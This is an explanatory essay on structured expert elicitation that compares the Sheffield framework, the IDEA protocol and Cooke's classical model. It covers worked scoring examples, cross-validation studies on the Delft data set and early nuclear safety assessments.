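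The facilitator fits a curve to the three probabilities and points out what it implies. At O'Hagan's workshop on long-term illness among the very old, the experts rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical. They accepted a lopsided one, although it assigned zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. They thought such a fall was too unlikely to matter.

### The rational impartial observer

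Experts seldom hold the same beliefs even after discussion, and O'Hagan doubts that forcing them to agree would produce a meaningful result. The facilitator instead asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing everyone's private estimates and hearing the discussion. The observer would see some merit in every expert's opinion, but more in some than in others.

The question lets experts agree on an answer while keeping their own opinions. For example, an expert who privately expects illness to rise by 30% may accept that a fair-minded listener would expect 15%. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, calls the result a consensus, whereas O'Hagan puts the word in quotation marks. O'Hagan's caution is justified, because the experts have agreed about what an outsider should conclude and may still disagree about the quantity.

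O'Hagan also uses the observer to explain whose opinion the final distribution represents, a question he thinks has no answer if the distribution is a weighted average. His explanation is only partly convincing. If probabilities measure personal belief, two rational and impartial people who start with different beliefs can hear the same discussion and reach different conclusions. The experts therefore have no single observer to describe. They are also judging how persuasive their own arguments were, and each may think any reasonable listener would side with them. Since they agree on the distribution by talking it through, a forceful colleague can still sway the result.

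In O'Hagan's experience, experts have never failed to agree on the observer's distribution. This makes the method practical, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a group can agree by compromising as well as by weighing the evidence. O'Hagan suggests comparing the group's distribution with the ones its members gave privately. If the group is much more certain than its members' differences would suggest, and nothing in the discussion justifies this, the facilitator should suspect groupthink.

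A group can still have good reasons to depart from all of its members' first opinions. For two quantities, the motor neurone specialists put more weight on low values than any of them had individually, because published data persuaded them to lower their upper limits.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA's developers refined the protocol in the American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Participants investigated the question and privately gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability. They then saw their group's estimates and discussed them, at first by email and later on a website where they could post news articles and data. Finally, each participant made a second private estimate, and the analysts averaged the group's best estimates.

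In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues explain why the protocol doesn't aim for consensus. People often reveal their first estimates when they defend them, so the discussion can't always be anonymous. The second estimate is anonymous, so someone who gave way to a confident colleague in the discussion can still disagree in private. Analysts can also show the client how much disagreement remains.

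The protocol leaves the choice of formula to the analyst, who usually weights everyone equally. Performance weights are also possible, though *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) found no guarantee that they improve the result. O'Hagan cites a 1985 paper by French, which proposed two reasonable consistency requirements for combining distributions and reported that no fixed formula can satisfy both.

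### One discussion, two results

Suppose a town has £20 million to repair its sea wall and asks three engineers what the work will cost. In their first private estimates, engineers A, B and C give medians of £10 million, £12 million and £30 million. C explains that she expects the foundations to need replacing. A mentions a survey that found them sound, and C replies that it covered only half the wall. The table shows what each engineer privately believes before and after this exchange, in millions of pounds. The last column assumes each engineer's uncertainty follows a normal curve.

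| Engineer | Median before | Median after | 90% range after | Chance of exceeding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 7 to 17 | under 1% |
| B | 12 | 14 | 9 to 19 | 2% |
| C | 30 | 24 | 18 to 30 | 86% |

Under IDEA, the analyst averages the three later distributions. The result has a median of about £15 million, a 90% range of £8 million to £28 million and a 30% chance that the repair exceeds the budget. Its curve has one hump around the costs that A and B expect and another around those that C expects.

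Under the Sheffield framework, the engineers might agree that an impartial observer would find the survey persuasive but not conclusive, and settle on a median of £14 million and a 15% chance of exceeding the budget. A lognormal curve that fits these numbers has a single peak and a 90% range of £8 million to £25 million. The engineers have heard the same arguments and hold the same private beliefs in both cases, but the Sheffield group reports half the risk of exceeding the budget.

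If the foundations are sound, the IDEA average gave too much weight to an argument the other engineers had good reason to reject. If they are rotten, the Sheffield group played down a correct warning. Another group might have found C more convincing and put the risk above 30%.

The two reports also give the town different information. The IDEA report shows that one engineer still expects the repair to exceed the budget. A standard Sheffield record contains C's first estimate and a summary of the discussion, but not what she privately believed afterwards. A facilitator could find out in only a few minutes by asking for a second private estimate before the group starts on the observer's distribution.

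### Evidence on discussion

Hanea and colleagues analysed the tournament forecasts of 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, who answered 155 questions over four years in groups of about ten. Most participants had better average Brier scores after the discussion than before. However, no comparison group answered twice without a discussion, so the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again, as it may have in some Delphi experiments.

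Among participants who answered at least 20 questions, those who posted more comments and shared or read more material tended to be more accurate. Discussion may have helped them, or conscientious people may both take part more and forecast better.

The discussions did not appear to make the participants' errors more alike. The correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after they talked. This is reassuring because adding people to a group does little to improve its average answer if they all share the same errors. But the participants met remotely, and Hanea and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in groups whose members seek status or guard information.

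Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and more active participants did not become noticeably more confident than others. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants narrowed their ranges because they saw other people's. Narrower ranges after a discussion may therefore not mean that the panel knows more.

In an earlier paper on the tournament, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that IDEA performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes.

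*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a remote elicitation with thirteen questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Part of this advantage is arithmetical, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. If the true value is 100 and two experts answer 80 and 110, their average of 95 is closer than either. Averaging would give any group this advantage, with or without IDEA. The paper also reports that feedback and discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further, which is better evidence for the protocol.

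### The Sheffield framework against a formula

Williams and colleagues used their ten factual questions to compare the Sheffield framework with equal weighting and with the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. For each question, they set the classical model's weights using the experts' answers to the other nine. They scored each method by squared error, which depends only on the median, and by logarithmic and quadratic scores, which depend on the whole distribution and improve when it puts more probability near the true value.

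| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weighting | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Sheffield framework | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The Sheffield framework did best on two of the three scores, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. But with three experts and ten questions, a few answers could change the ranking.

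The order of the study also favoured the Sheffield framework. The experts first answered alone, and Williams and colleagues applied the formulas to those answers. In the Sheffield meeting, the same experts saw the questions again, heard one another's reasons and had a facilitator to explain anything unclear, which they said was useful. The study therefore can't separate the value of agreeing on a distribution from the value of discussion, explanation or second thoughts. Averaging private estimates made after the discussion, as IDEA does, might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't collect such estimates.

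The Sheffield distributions also tended to be the narrowest. Their good scores suggest that much of this confidence was justified on these questions, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowness could also reflect overconfidence.

### Time and skill

A Sheffield workshop needs all the experts to be free at the same time, often for a full day. O'Hagan's workshop produced distributions for three age groups. Williams and colleagues had only three experts but still had to change the standard procedure to fit the experts' schedules, so the experts completed the private stage online without a facilitator. Meeting by video is a reasonable alternative, but involving everyone is harder.

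The framework's developers have given different accounts of how much skill the facilitator needs. The University of Sheffield's website for the framework suggests that an untrained person can run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully. O'Hagan's view in his article is that the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation, and that this matters as much as the experts' knowledge of the subject. A novice can learn from written instructions which questions to ask and in what order, but the instructions are less help when a senior expert is winning an argument by persistence, so O'Hagan's stricter advice is safer for important decisions.

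IDEA is easier to arrange because experts can take part by email or on a website. This suits ecologists, who often can't afford to bring a panel together. It also suited *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which applied IDEA to AI risk and had to draw on several specialised fields. The facilitator still has to circulate estimates, clear up misunderstandings and keep the discussion going, but doesn't have to bring the group to agreement. The main weakness of a remote discussion is that busy panellists can easily ignore it.

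A client with many quantities to estimate can combine a meeting with remote work. The experts meet to judge the most important quantities. By then they understand the kind of judgment the analyst wants, so they can answer a questionnaire about the rest. O'Hagan similarly sent his experts questions a few days after their workshop, asking how rates of illness would change under alternative scenarios.

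## Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, uses calibration questions to find out which experts give accurate ranges. It gives more weight to those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow enough to be useful. Neither the Sheffield framework nor IDEA requires the analyst to find out which experts are accurate. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) connects the model's name with classical statistics, in which researchers test a hypothesis against data.

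Cooke's classical model treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Someone who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for many quantities is claiming that about 5% of the true values will fall below her 5% quantiles, 45% between those and her medians, 45% between her medians and her 95% quantiles, and 5% above those. The analyst tests this claim by counting how many of the true values for the calibration questions fall in each range.

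### Scoring accuracy

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, whose expected shares of the true values are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). From N calibration questions, the analyst finds the observed shares s and calculates

2N · Σ s · ln(s/p)

adding up over the four intervals and counting an empty interval as zero. The result is 0 if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's quantiles are accurate and the questions are independent, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the shares add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth.) The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the calculated result.

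Suppose two experts each answer ten questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2N · Σ s · ln(s/p) | | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Statistical accuracy score | | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

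Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges. An accurate expert would do that badly about once in 10,000 tests.

Expert A missed two true values, one more than expected, but still got 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. A score of 1 would require half a true value to fall in an interval, which is impossible. Hanea and Nane note that a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. The test also penalises ranges that are too wide, so an expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five above the expert's medians and five below, would score 0.55.

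### Scoring information

An accurate expert may still give ranges too wide to be useful. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is relative to a flat background distribution. The analyst first finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and, if known, the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. For each of the expert's four intervals, p is the probability assigned to the interval and r is the share of the background range it covers. The score for one question is Σ p · ln(p/r), summed over the four intervals, and the analyst averages this score over the questions.

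If the background range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the width of the 90% range, with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.15. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within that range. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although their 90% range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

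The background range depends on everyone's answers, so one expert's extreme estimate can change another's information score. The analyst also has to choose the background distribution, and Hanea and Nane advise making it flat on a logarithmic scale when answers span about four orders of magnitude or more.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, or zero if their accuracy score is below a cut-off. Suppose expert A gives low, middle and high estimates like 30, 50 and 70 on every question, and expert B gives estimates like 40, 50 and 60. The two scores multiply to about 0.46 for A and 0.0001 for B, so B would receive about 0.02% of the weight even without a cut-off.

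B could not match A by giving narrower ranges. Each halving of the ranges would raise B's information score by about 0.6, so B would need about 7,400 halvings, even if the narrower ranges missed no additional true values.

The model is designed so that experts' weights depend mostly on their accuracy. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Information therefore matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy. In the Great Lakes study that Colson and Cooke describe, the two best experts had accuracy scores of 0.45 and 0.10. The second expert was about 2.6 times as informative as the first, so their weights were 65% and 35%. The other seven received no weight, including the one with the highest information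 score, who was also the least accurate.

Analysts can set the cut-off so low that every expert receives some weight, use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or optimise it. To optimise it, they drop experts one at a time, starting with the least accurate. After each removal, they score the combined distribution on the calibration questions as if it came from another expert. They keep the combination with the highest product of accuracy and information.

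A computer could instead search all possible weights for the highest-scoring combination. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights often don't reflect how well each expert did. Experts might also misstate their beliefs to influence the result.

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can give absurd answers. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the limits gives 45 to 55, a range that both experts think almost certainly does not contain the true value. Colson and Cooke compared equally weighted averages of both kinds in 33 studies. The averages of quantiles had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 of them, while the averages of distributions never scored below 0.04.

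These weights are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question rather than the average. An expert who knows little about one question can then widen her range and lose influence on that question alone. This works only if experts can tell when they know less, and Cooke has anecdotal evidence that they get better at this with more training. Global weights produced a better combination than item weights in only six of the 33 studies.

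### In what sense honesty pays

A scoring rule is strictly proper if people can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. Many such rules score each answer separately, which Cooke considers unsuitable for weighting experts. If an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, her total score under these rules is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model scores her answers as a set, so 100 heads in a row would greatly lower her score. Nane and Cooke (2024) distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*.

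The classical model's weights are strictly proper only in the long run, as the number of calibration questions grows. The proof also requires a cut-off and assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent.

Honest answers are guaranteed to earn the best expected score only in the long run, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in a typical study with ten questions. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow normal curves and honest answers would earn her an information score of 1. If she reports her 7% and 93% quantiles as her 5% and 95% quantiles, her expected accuracy score falls by about 6%, but her information score rises by about 10%. She can therefore expect a slightly higher product of the two scores by exaggerating her confidence. The gain is small, and few experts would think of trying this.

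### What ten questions can show

Ten questions are also too few for a precise test. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test is to have at least five expected answers in each interval, but with ten questions the expected number in each outer interval is only 0.5. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, missing equally often on each side, she still has about a 70% chance of scoring above 0.05.

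Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but replies that panels usually contain such differences. About a third of the experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies scored below 0.0001, which is very unlikely to be bad luck if the questions are independent. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions when a study has no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day.

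The reply justifies giving B almost no weight, but not the precise weights given to the better experts. If one more true value had fallen just above A's 95% quantile instead of just below it, A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Hanea and Nane give an odder example, in which two experts state identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians. The first expert's four medians are exactly right, but that expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the rules count a true value equal to the median as falling below it. They warn against concluding that the second expert is much better calibrated. Yet the formula multiplies by these scores, so the second would get more than twice the first's weight if both were equally informative.

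The accuracy score also records only which interval contains the true value, so a near miss counts the same as a large one. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compared this score with four measures that use the true value's exact position, using data from 49 studies with 530 experts. One of them, the Anderson–Darling test, gave similar results to the chi-square score, which suggests that ignoring the exact position does little harm. Nane and Cooke had proposed another of the four because it doesn't depend on the chi-square approximation, which is poor with ten questions, but Rongen and colleagues found that it overlooked important biases.

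### Questions that share a cause

The test assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If the questions concern economic growth in ten countries and a recession that nobody could have foreseen hits all of them, every expert may overestimate growth in many of the countries because of that one event.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts answering related seed questions and found that up to 68% of perfectly accurate experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should. He estimates that the 18 to 21 questions used in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional related question adds less information, and if the correlation between every pair is at least 0.25, the total never exceeds that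 of about 15 independent questions.

A simple correction is to reduce N to the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the ten questions in the worked example are equivalent to only five independent ones, A's score rises to 0.93 and B's to 0.014. A's score is then about 65 times B's, instead of 8,400 times, and a cut-off of 0.01 would no longer exclude B.

To test how much dependence between questions matters, Calleo assumed that the questions in 45 published studies carried 50% to 80% as much information as independent questions would. Correcting for this moved more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the percentage assumed. Many results would therefore barely change. Calleo also cautions that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst models the relationship between questions.

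### When one or two experts decide the answer

Optimising the cut-off often leaves very few experts with any weight, which a client who recruited a larger panel may reasonably question. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one expert received all the weight in 13 studies with item weights and in 15 with global weights.

Colson and Cooke reply that adding other experts often only dilutes the best expert's judgments. In the Great Lakes study, the two-expert combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for equal weighting. Equal weighting also gave 90% ranges that were 34% wider on average, with similar medians.

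Such comparisons favour the classical model. Cooke found that performance weighting achieved a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weighting in 53 of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier comparisons of this kind because they judge the combinations by the same formula and questions that set the weights. Cooke treats such results only as a first hurdle before testing on questions not used to set the weights.

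Cooke also argues that experts with zero weight have not been rejected. The analyst records their reasons, and their estimates help to set the background range. Hanea and Nane illustrate the value of these experts with a study of ice sheets and sea level, in which removing one zero-weight expert from the panel lowered the combination's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3. This shows that an expert with zero weight can still affect the result. It is weak evidence that the expert contributed knowledge, since Hanea and Nane say that a difference of that size between two experts means little.

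The method has a bigger problem when every expert is inaccurate. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert scored above 0.05. If the best expert on such a panel scores 0.0001 and the rest score far lower, nearly all the weight goes to someone whose ranges are still very poor. Hanea and Nane say equal weighting seems much better in these cases.

### Removing an expert or a question

Analysts routinely check robustness by recalculating the result without each expert in turn, then without each calibration question. De Nooy (2025) did this for 49 studies in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Cooke's Classical Model*, and recorded how much the accuracy score of the experts' combined judgments changed. Scores were steadier with larger panels. Scores for combinations with item weights also became steadier in studies with 17 or more calibration questions, but those with global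 weights showed no clear trend with the number of questions.

These checks measure the stability of the accuracy score, but a client cares more about the answers to the target questions, such as the estimated cost of a flood. The score can change a lot while those answers barely move, or the reverse, so the analyst should also report how much the answers change when each calibration question is removed. If dropping one question about last year's rainfall shifts most of the weight to another expert and doubles the estimated cost, the client should see both estimates.

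### Fairness to the experts

Cooke sets four principles for combining experts' judgments: accountability, testing against data, neutrality, and fairness. Neutrality means encouraging experts to state their true opinions. By fairness he means that nobody judges the experts before seeing their answers, so everyone starts equal and a junior researcher can outweigh a professor. A scientist with decades of experience may resent losing all influence because of ten questions.

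The experts also agree to the method before they know their scores. Cooke calls the outcome a "rational consensus" because the experts have agreed on how to combine their judgments, though none of them has to share the resulting view. This is a more modest claim than in the Sheffield framework, where experts must agree on what an impartial observer would believe. But the experts' consent is a good defence of the weighting only if they understood how easily the formula could give them no weight.

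Fairness also depends on which questions the analyst chooses. If a panel on flood damage consists of engineers and economists, and eight of the ten calibration questions concern engineering, the economists' judgments may get less weight because they don't know engineering. Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the questions across disciplines or, if resources allow, giving each discipline its own panel and questions. With separate panels, the economists' scores would depend only on economics questions, but the analyst would have to find a full set of calibration questions for each field.

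## Tests of performance weighting on new questions

Performance weighting almost always beats equal weighting on the calibration questions used to set the weights. This proves little, because some experts will have scored well by luck. If ten people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them gets seven or more right. An analyst who gave the best guesser all the weight would probably score well on those ten tosses, but would have only a 50% chance of guessing the eleventh correctly.

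A fairer test would use the answers to the target questions, but these rarely become available. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. They compute the weights from some of the calibration questions (the training set) and score both methods on the rest (the test set).

### Choosing the size of the training set

With ten calibration questions, an analyst might train on eight and test on two. There are 45 ways to choose the eight, so the analyst repeats the calculation for each and averages the scores.

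A small training set can't separate good experts from lucky ones, so the weights vary widely from one training set to the next. A large training set gives steadier weights but leaves few questions for the test. With two test questions, the accuracy score can take only five values, which makes it hard to tell two methods apart.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tried several training-set sizes on 33 studies. The last column of the table shows the geometric mean, over the studies, of the ratio of performance weighting's combined score (accuracy times information) to equal weighting's. A value above 1 favours performance weighting.

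| Share of questions in the training set | Studies favouring performance weighting | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |

If neither method were better, performance weighting would win 19 or more of the 33 studies about a quarter of the time, but 26 or more only about once in a thousand times. Colson and Cooke recommend the 80% split, partly because its weights are closest to those a study would use in practice. That is a good reason, but 80% is also one of the two sizes at which performance weighting won most often. Even at 80%, performance weighting had a far smaller lead than on the questions used to set the weights, where the ratio was 3.36.

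Weights can remain unstable even when 80% of the calibration questions are used for training. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. There were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for training. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions were chosen. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation tests the method but cannot validate the weights in any one study.

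### The Delft data set

Most of these tests use data from real elicitations that Cooke and Louis Goossens collected at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports the results of 45 studies, which each had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions. Later studies were more uniform and better funded. By 2020 there were 49 of these later studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in total. Their subjects include volcanoes, invasive fish, infections from blood transfusions, gas pipes and airport safety.

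The data set is good evidence about how professional panels perform on verifiable scientific and technical quantities. It contains few studies of politics or conflict, and it can't show how well the method works for rare, one-off or distant events, because a calibration question needs a known answer.

### The dispute over new questions

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether the classical model gives experts a reason to be honest about each quantity. He also tested how well the model predicts answers that were not used to set its weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others, and scored the prediction for the missing one. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur about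 21% of the time, and the 14 studies were not a random sample.

Cooke objected that this test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the combination gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail and recalculates the weights from the other nine tosses, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second. The combination now gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. If the analyst removes a head instead, the combination gives heads only a 32% chance and is tested on a head.

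The objection is sound, and it still applies in part to larger test sets. If the analyst removes two tosses, the weights stay equal for the 25 of 45 possible pairs that contain one head and one tail. For the other 20 pairs, the weights tilt even further the wrong way. Later tests may therefore also somewhat underestimate how well performance weighting works.

Cooke's test used 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions each. He split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated Clemen's procedure on more of the Delft studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke (2016) reports in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical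 Model* that many of their scores differ greatly from the published ones, and that he could not identify six of the 28 studies. These discrepancies make both results hard to rely on.

Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani published a much larger test in 2014. They took 62 studies and tried every possible split of the questions in each, which is 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weighting did better in 45 of the 62. Some of the 62 were parts of a single large study, which the researchers had divided to save computing time. Colson and Cooke later excluded those parts, along with any studies that were also in their own set of 33, and performance weighting still did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

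In 2017 Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of Eggstaff's code on the 33 newer studies, and the table above shows the results. In 2020 Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, again using 80% of the questions for training, and performance weighting did better in 42. The evidence is only partly new because the 49 studies include the earlier 33. But if the results for those 33 stayed the same, performance weighting did better in all 16 added studies.

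Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, so that an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

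This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on these questions. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because ten questions may measure differences in skill too poorly for the weights to help. The cross-validation results are better evidence for performance weighting. Their main weakness is that Cooke or his collaborators produced most of them.

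### Accuracy against information

Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting because it was more informative, though it was less statistically accurate. Across the 49 studies, its statistical accuracy on the test questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, its information score was about twice that of equal weighting when the training set held at least half of the questions, which corresponds to 90% ranges roughly half as wide.

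The loss of accuracy is modest, since even a perfectly accurate forecaster would score only about 0.5 on average. But a client who mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer equal weighting, while one who can't make a decision with very wide ranges might accept slightly less accuracy to get narrower ones. Multiplying the two scores is one way to make this trade-off, and a client could reasonably make it differently.

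Performance weighting helped most when the panel contained a very good expert. In panels whose best expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, performance weighting's combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.2 times in other panels. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions mattered less.

### Averaging quantiles and averaging distributions

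An equally weighted average of quantiles, unlike one of distributions, ignores how far apart the experts are.

Suppose two engineers estimate how many days a repair will take. Their beliefs follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 5 days, centred on 20 days for the first engineer and 40 for the second. Their 90% ranges are about 12 to 28 days and 32 to 48 days. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 22 to 38 days, which is as wide as each engineer's range. If the second engineer's curve were the same but centred on 400 days, the averaged range would move but not widen.

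Averaging the distributions gives each engineer's curve half of the probability. The 90% range then runs from about 14 to 46 days, twice as wide as the range from averaging quantiles. Averaging quantiles leaves the variance at 25, the same as each engineer's. Averaging the distributions includes the engineers' disagreement in the stated uncertainty by adding the variance between their two centres, which is 100, for a total of 125.

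Some statisticians have recommended averaging quantiles, but this method had the best combined score in only four of the 33 studies in which Cooke compared the two kinds of average with performance weighting. Averaging quantiles may suit a panel whose members already give accurate ranges, because adding their disagreement could then make the combined range too wide. But most experts in the Delft studies had accuracy scores below 0.05, so most panels need the extra width.

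### How much closer the best estimates are

How the experts' answers are averaged also affects the single best estimate. Suppose one expert's median is 1 and another's is 9, and each thinks the truth is as likely to be three times higher as three times lower. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their averaged lognormal distributions is 3, because a high estimate raises an average more than it raises a median.

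In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, measured this effect across the 49 studies. They compared three methods with the simplest one, an equally weighted average of the experts' medians:

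- The median of the performance-weighted distribution was 58% closer to the truth.
- A performance-weighted average of the medians was 43% closer.
- The median of the equally weighted distribution was 29% closer.

These percentages come from ratios of errors. "58% closer" means that the simplest method's error was typically 1.58 times as large, so switching would remove about 37% of it. The other two figures correspond to reductions of about 30% and 22%. The version in the *International Journal of Forecasting* revised the first figure to 65% and the third to 46%. By the same arithmetic, these correspond to reductions of about 39% and 32%, although that version describes the 65% and 46% themselves as reductions in error.

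Much of the improvement comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, which requires no calibration questions. An analyst who already averages distributions with equal weights would gain less from performance weighting. The error with equal weights is about 1.22 times the error with performance weights in the 2019 figures, and about 1.13 times in the published figures.

Neither version describes separate training and test questions for this comparison, so part of performance weighting's advantage may come from setting and testing the weights on the same answers. Eggstaff and colleagues separated the two sets of questions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same answers many times, so their large number adds little certainty, but the result suggests that performance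 weighting improves best estimates on new questions.

### An ecological case

Hemming and colleagues tested performance weighting on the IDEA elicitation about the Great Barrier Reef, in which 58 people in eight groups had answered 13 questions. Users of IDEA often average quantiles, so the researchers compared that method with equal weighting of distributions and several kinds of performance weighting.

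Averaging quantiles had a median combined score of 0.14 across the eight groups. Equal weighting of distributions scored 0.41, and the two versions of performance weighting with an optimised cut-off scored 0.50 and 0.60. Averaging quantiles also gave the most overconfident 90% ranges, which typically contained 77% of the true values, compared with 85% for the other methods.

Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test the results, which should have favoured performance weighting. But the two optimised versions had the same median accuracy score as equal weighting, 0.36, and scored higher only on information. In some groups, the optimised versions' best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's. The researchers therefore do not promise an improvement, and leave decision makers to judge whether the method is worth the time and effort.

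Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts cross-validate within each study and consider equal weighting if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set its weights. In one of their 33 studies, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.61 on those questions, compared with 0.36 for equal weighting. On held-back questions, its score was less than half that of equal weighting. With only ten calibration questions, a narrow win for either method could be luck, but a reversal that large is a good reason to weight the experts equally.

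## Nuclear safety, earthquake hazard and official guidance

Nuclear regulators needed elicitation early because they had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used event trees and fault trees to break a meltdown into failures of pumps, valves and operators. Operating records covered some of these failures, and the team relied on experts for others. It documented the experts' answers, which made it obvious how widely the answers differed. The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of five times in either direction.

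In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether these probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figure in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

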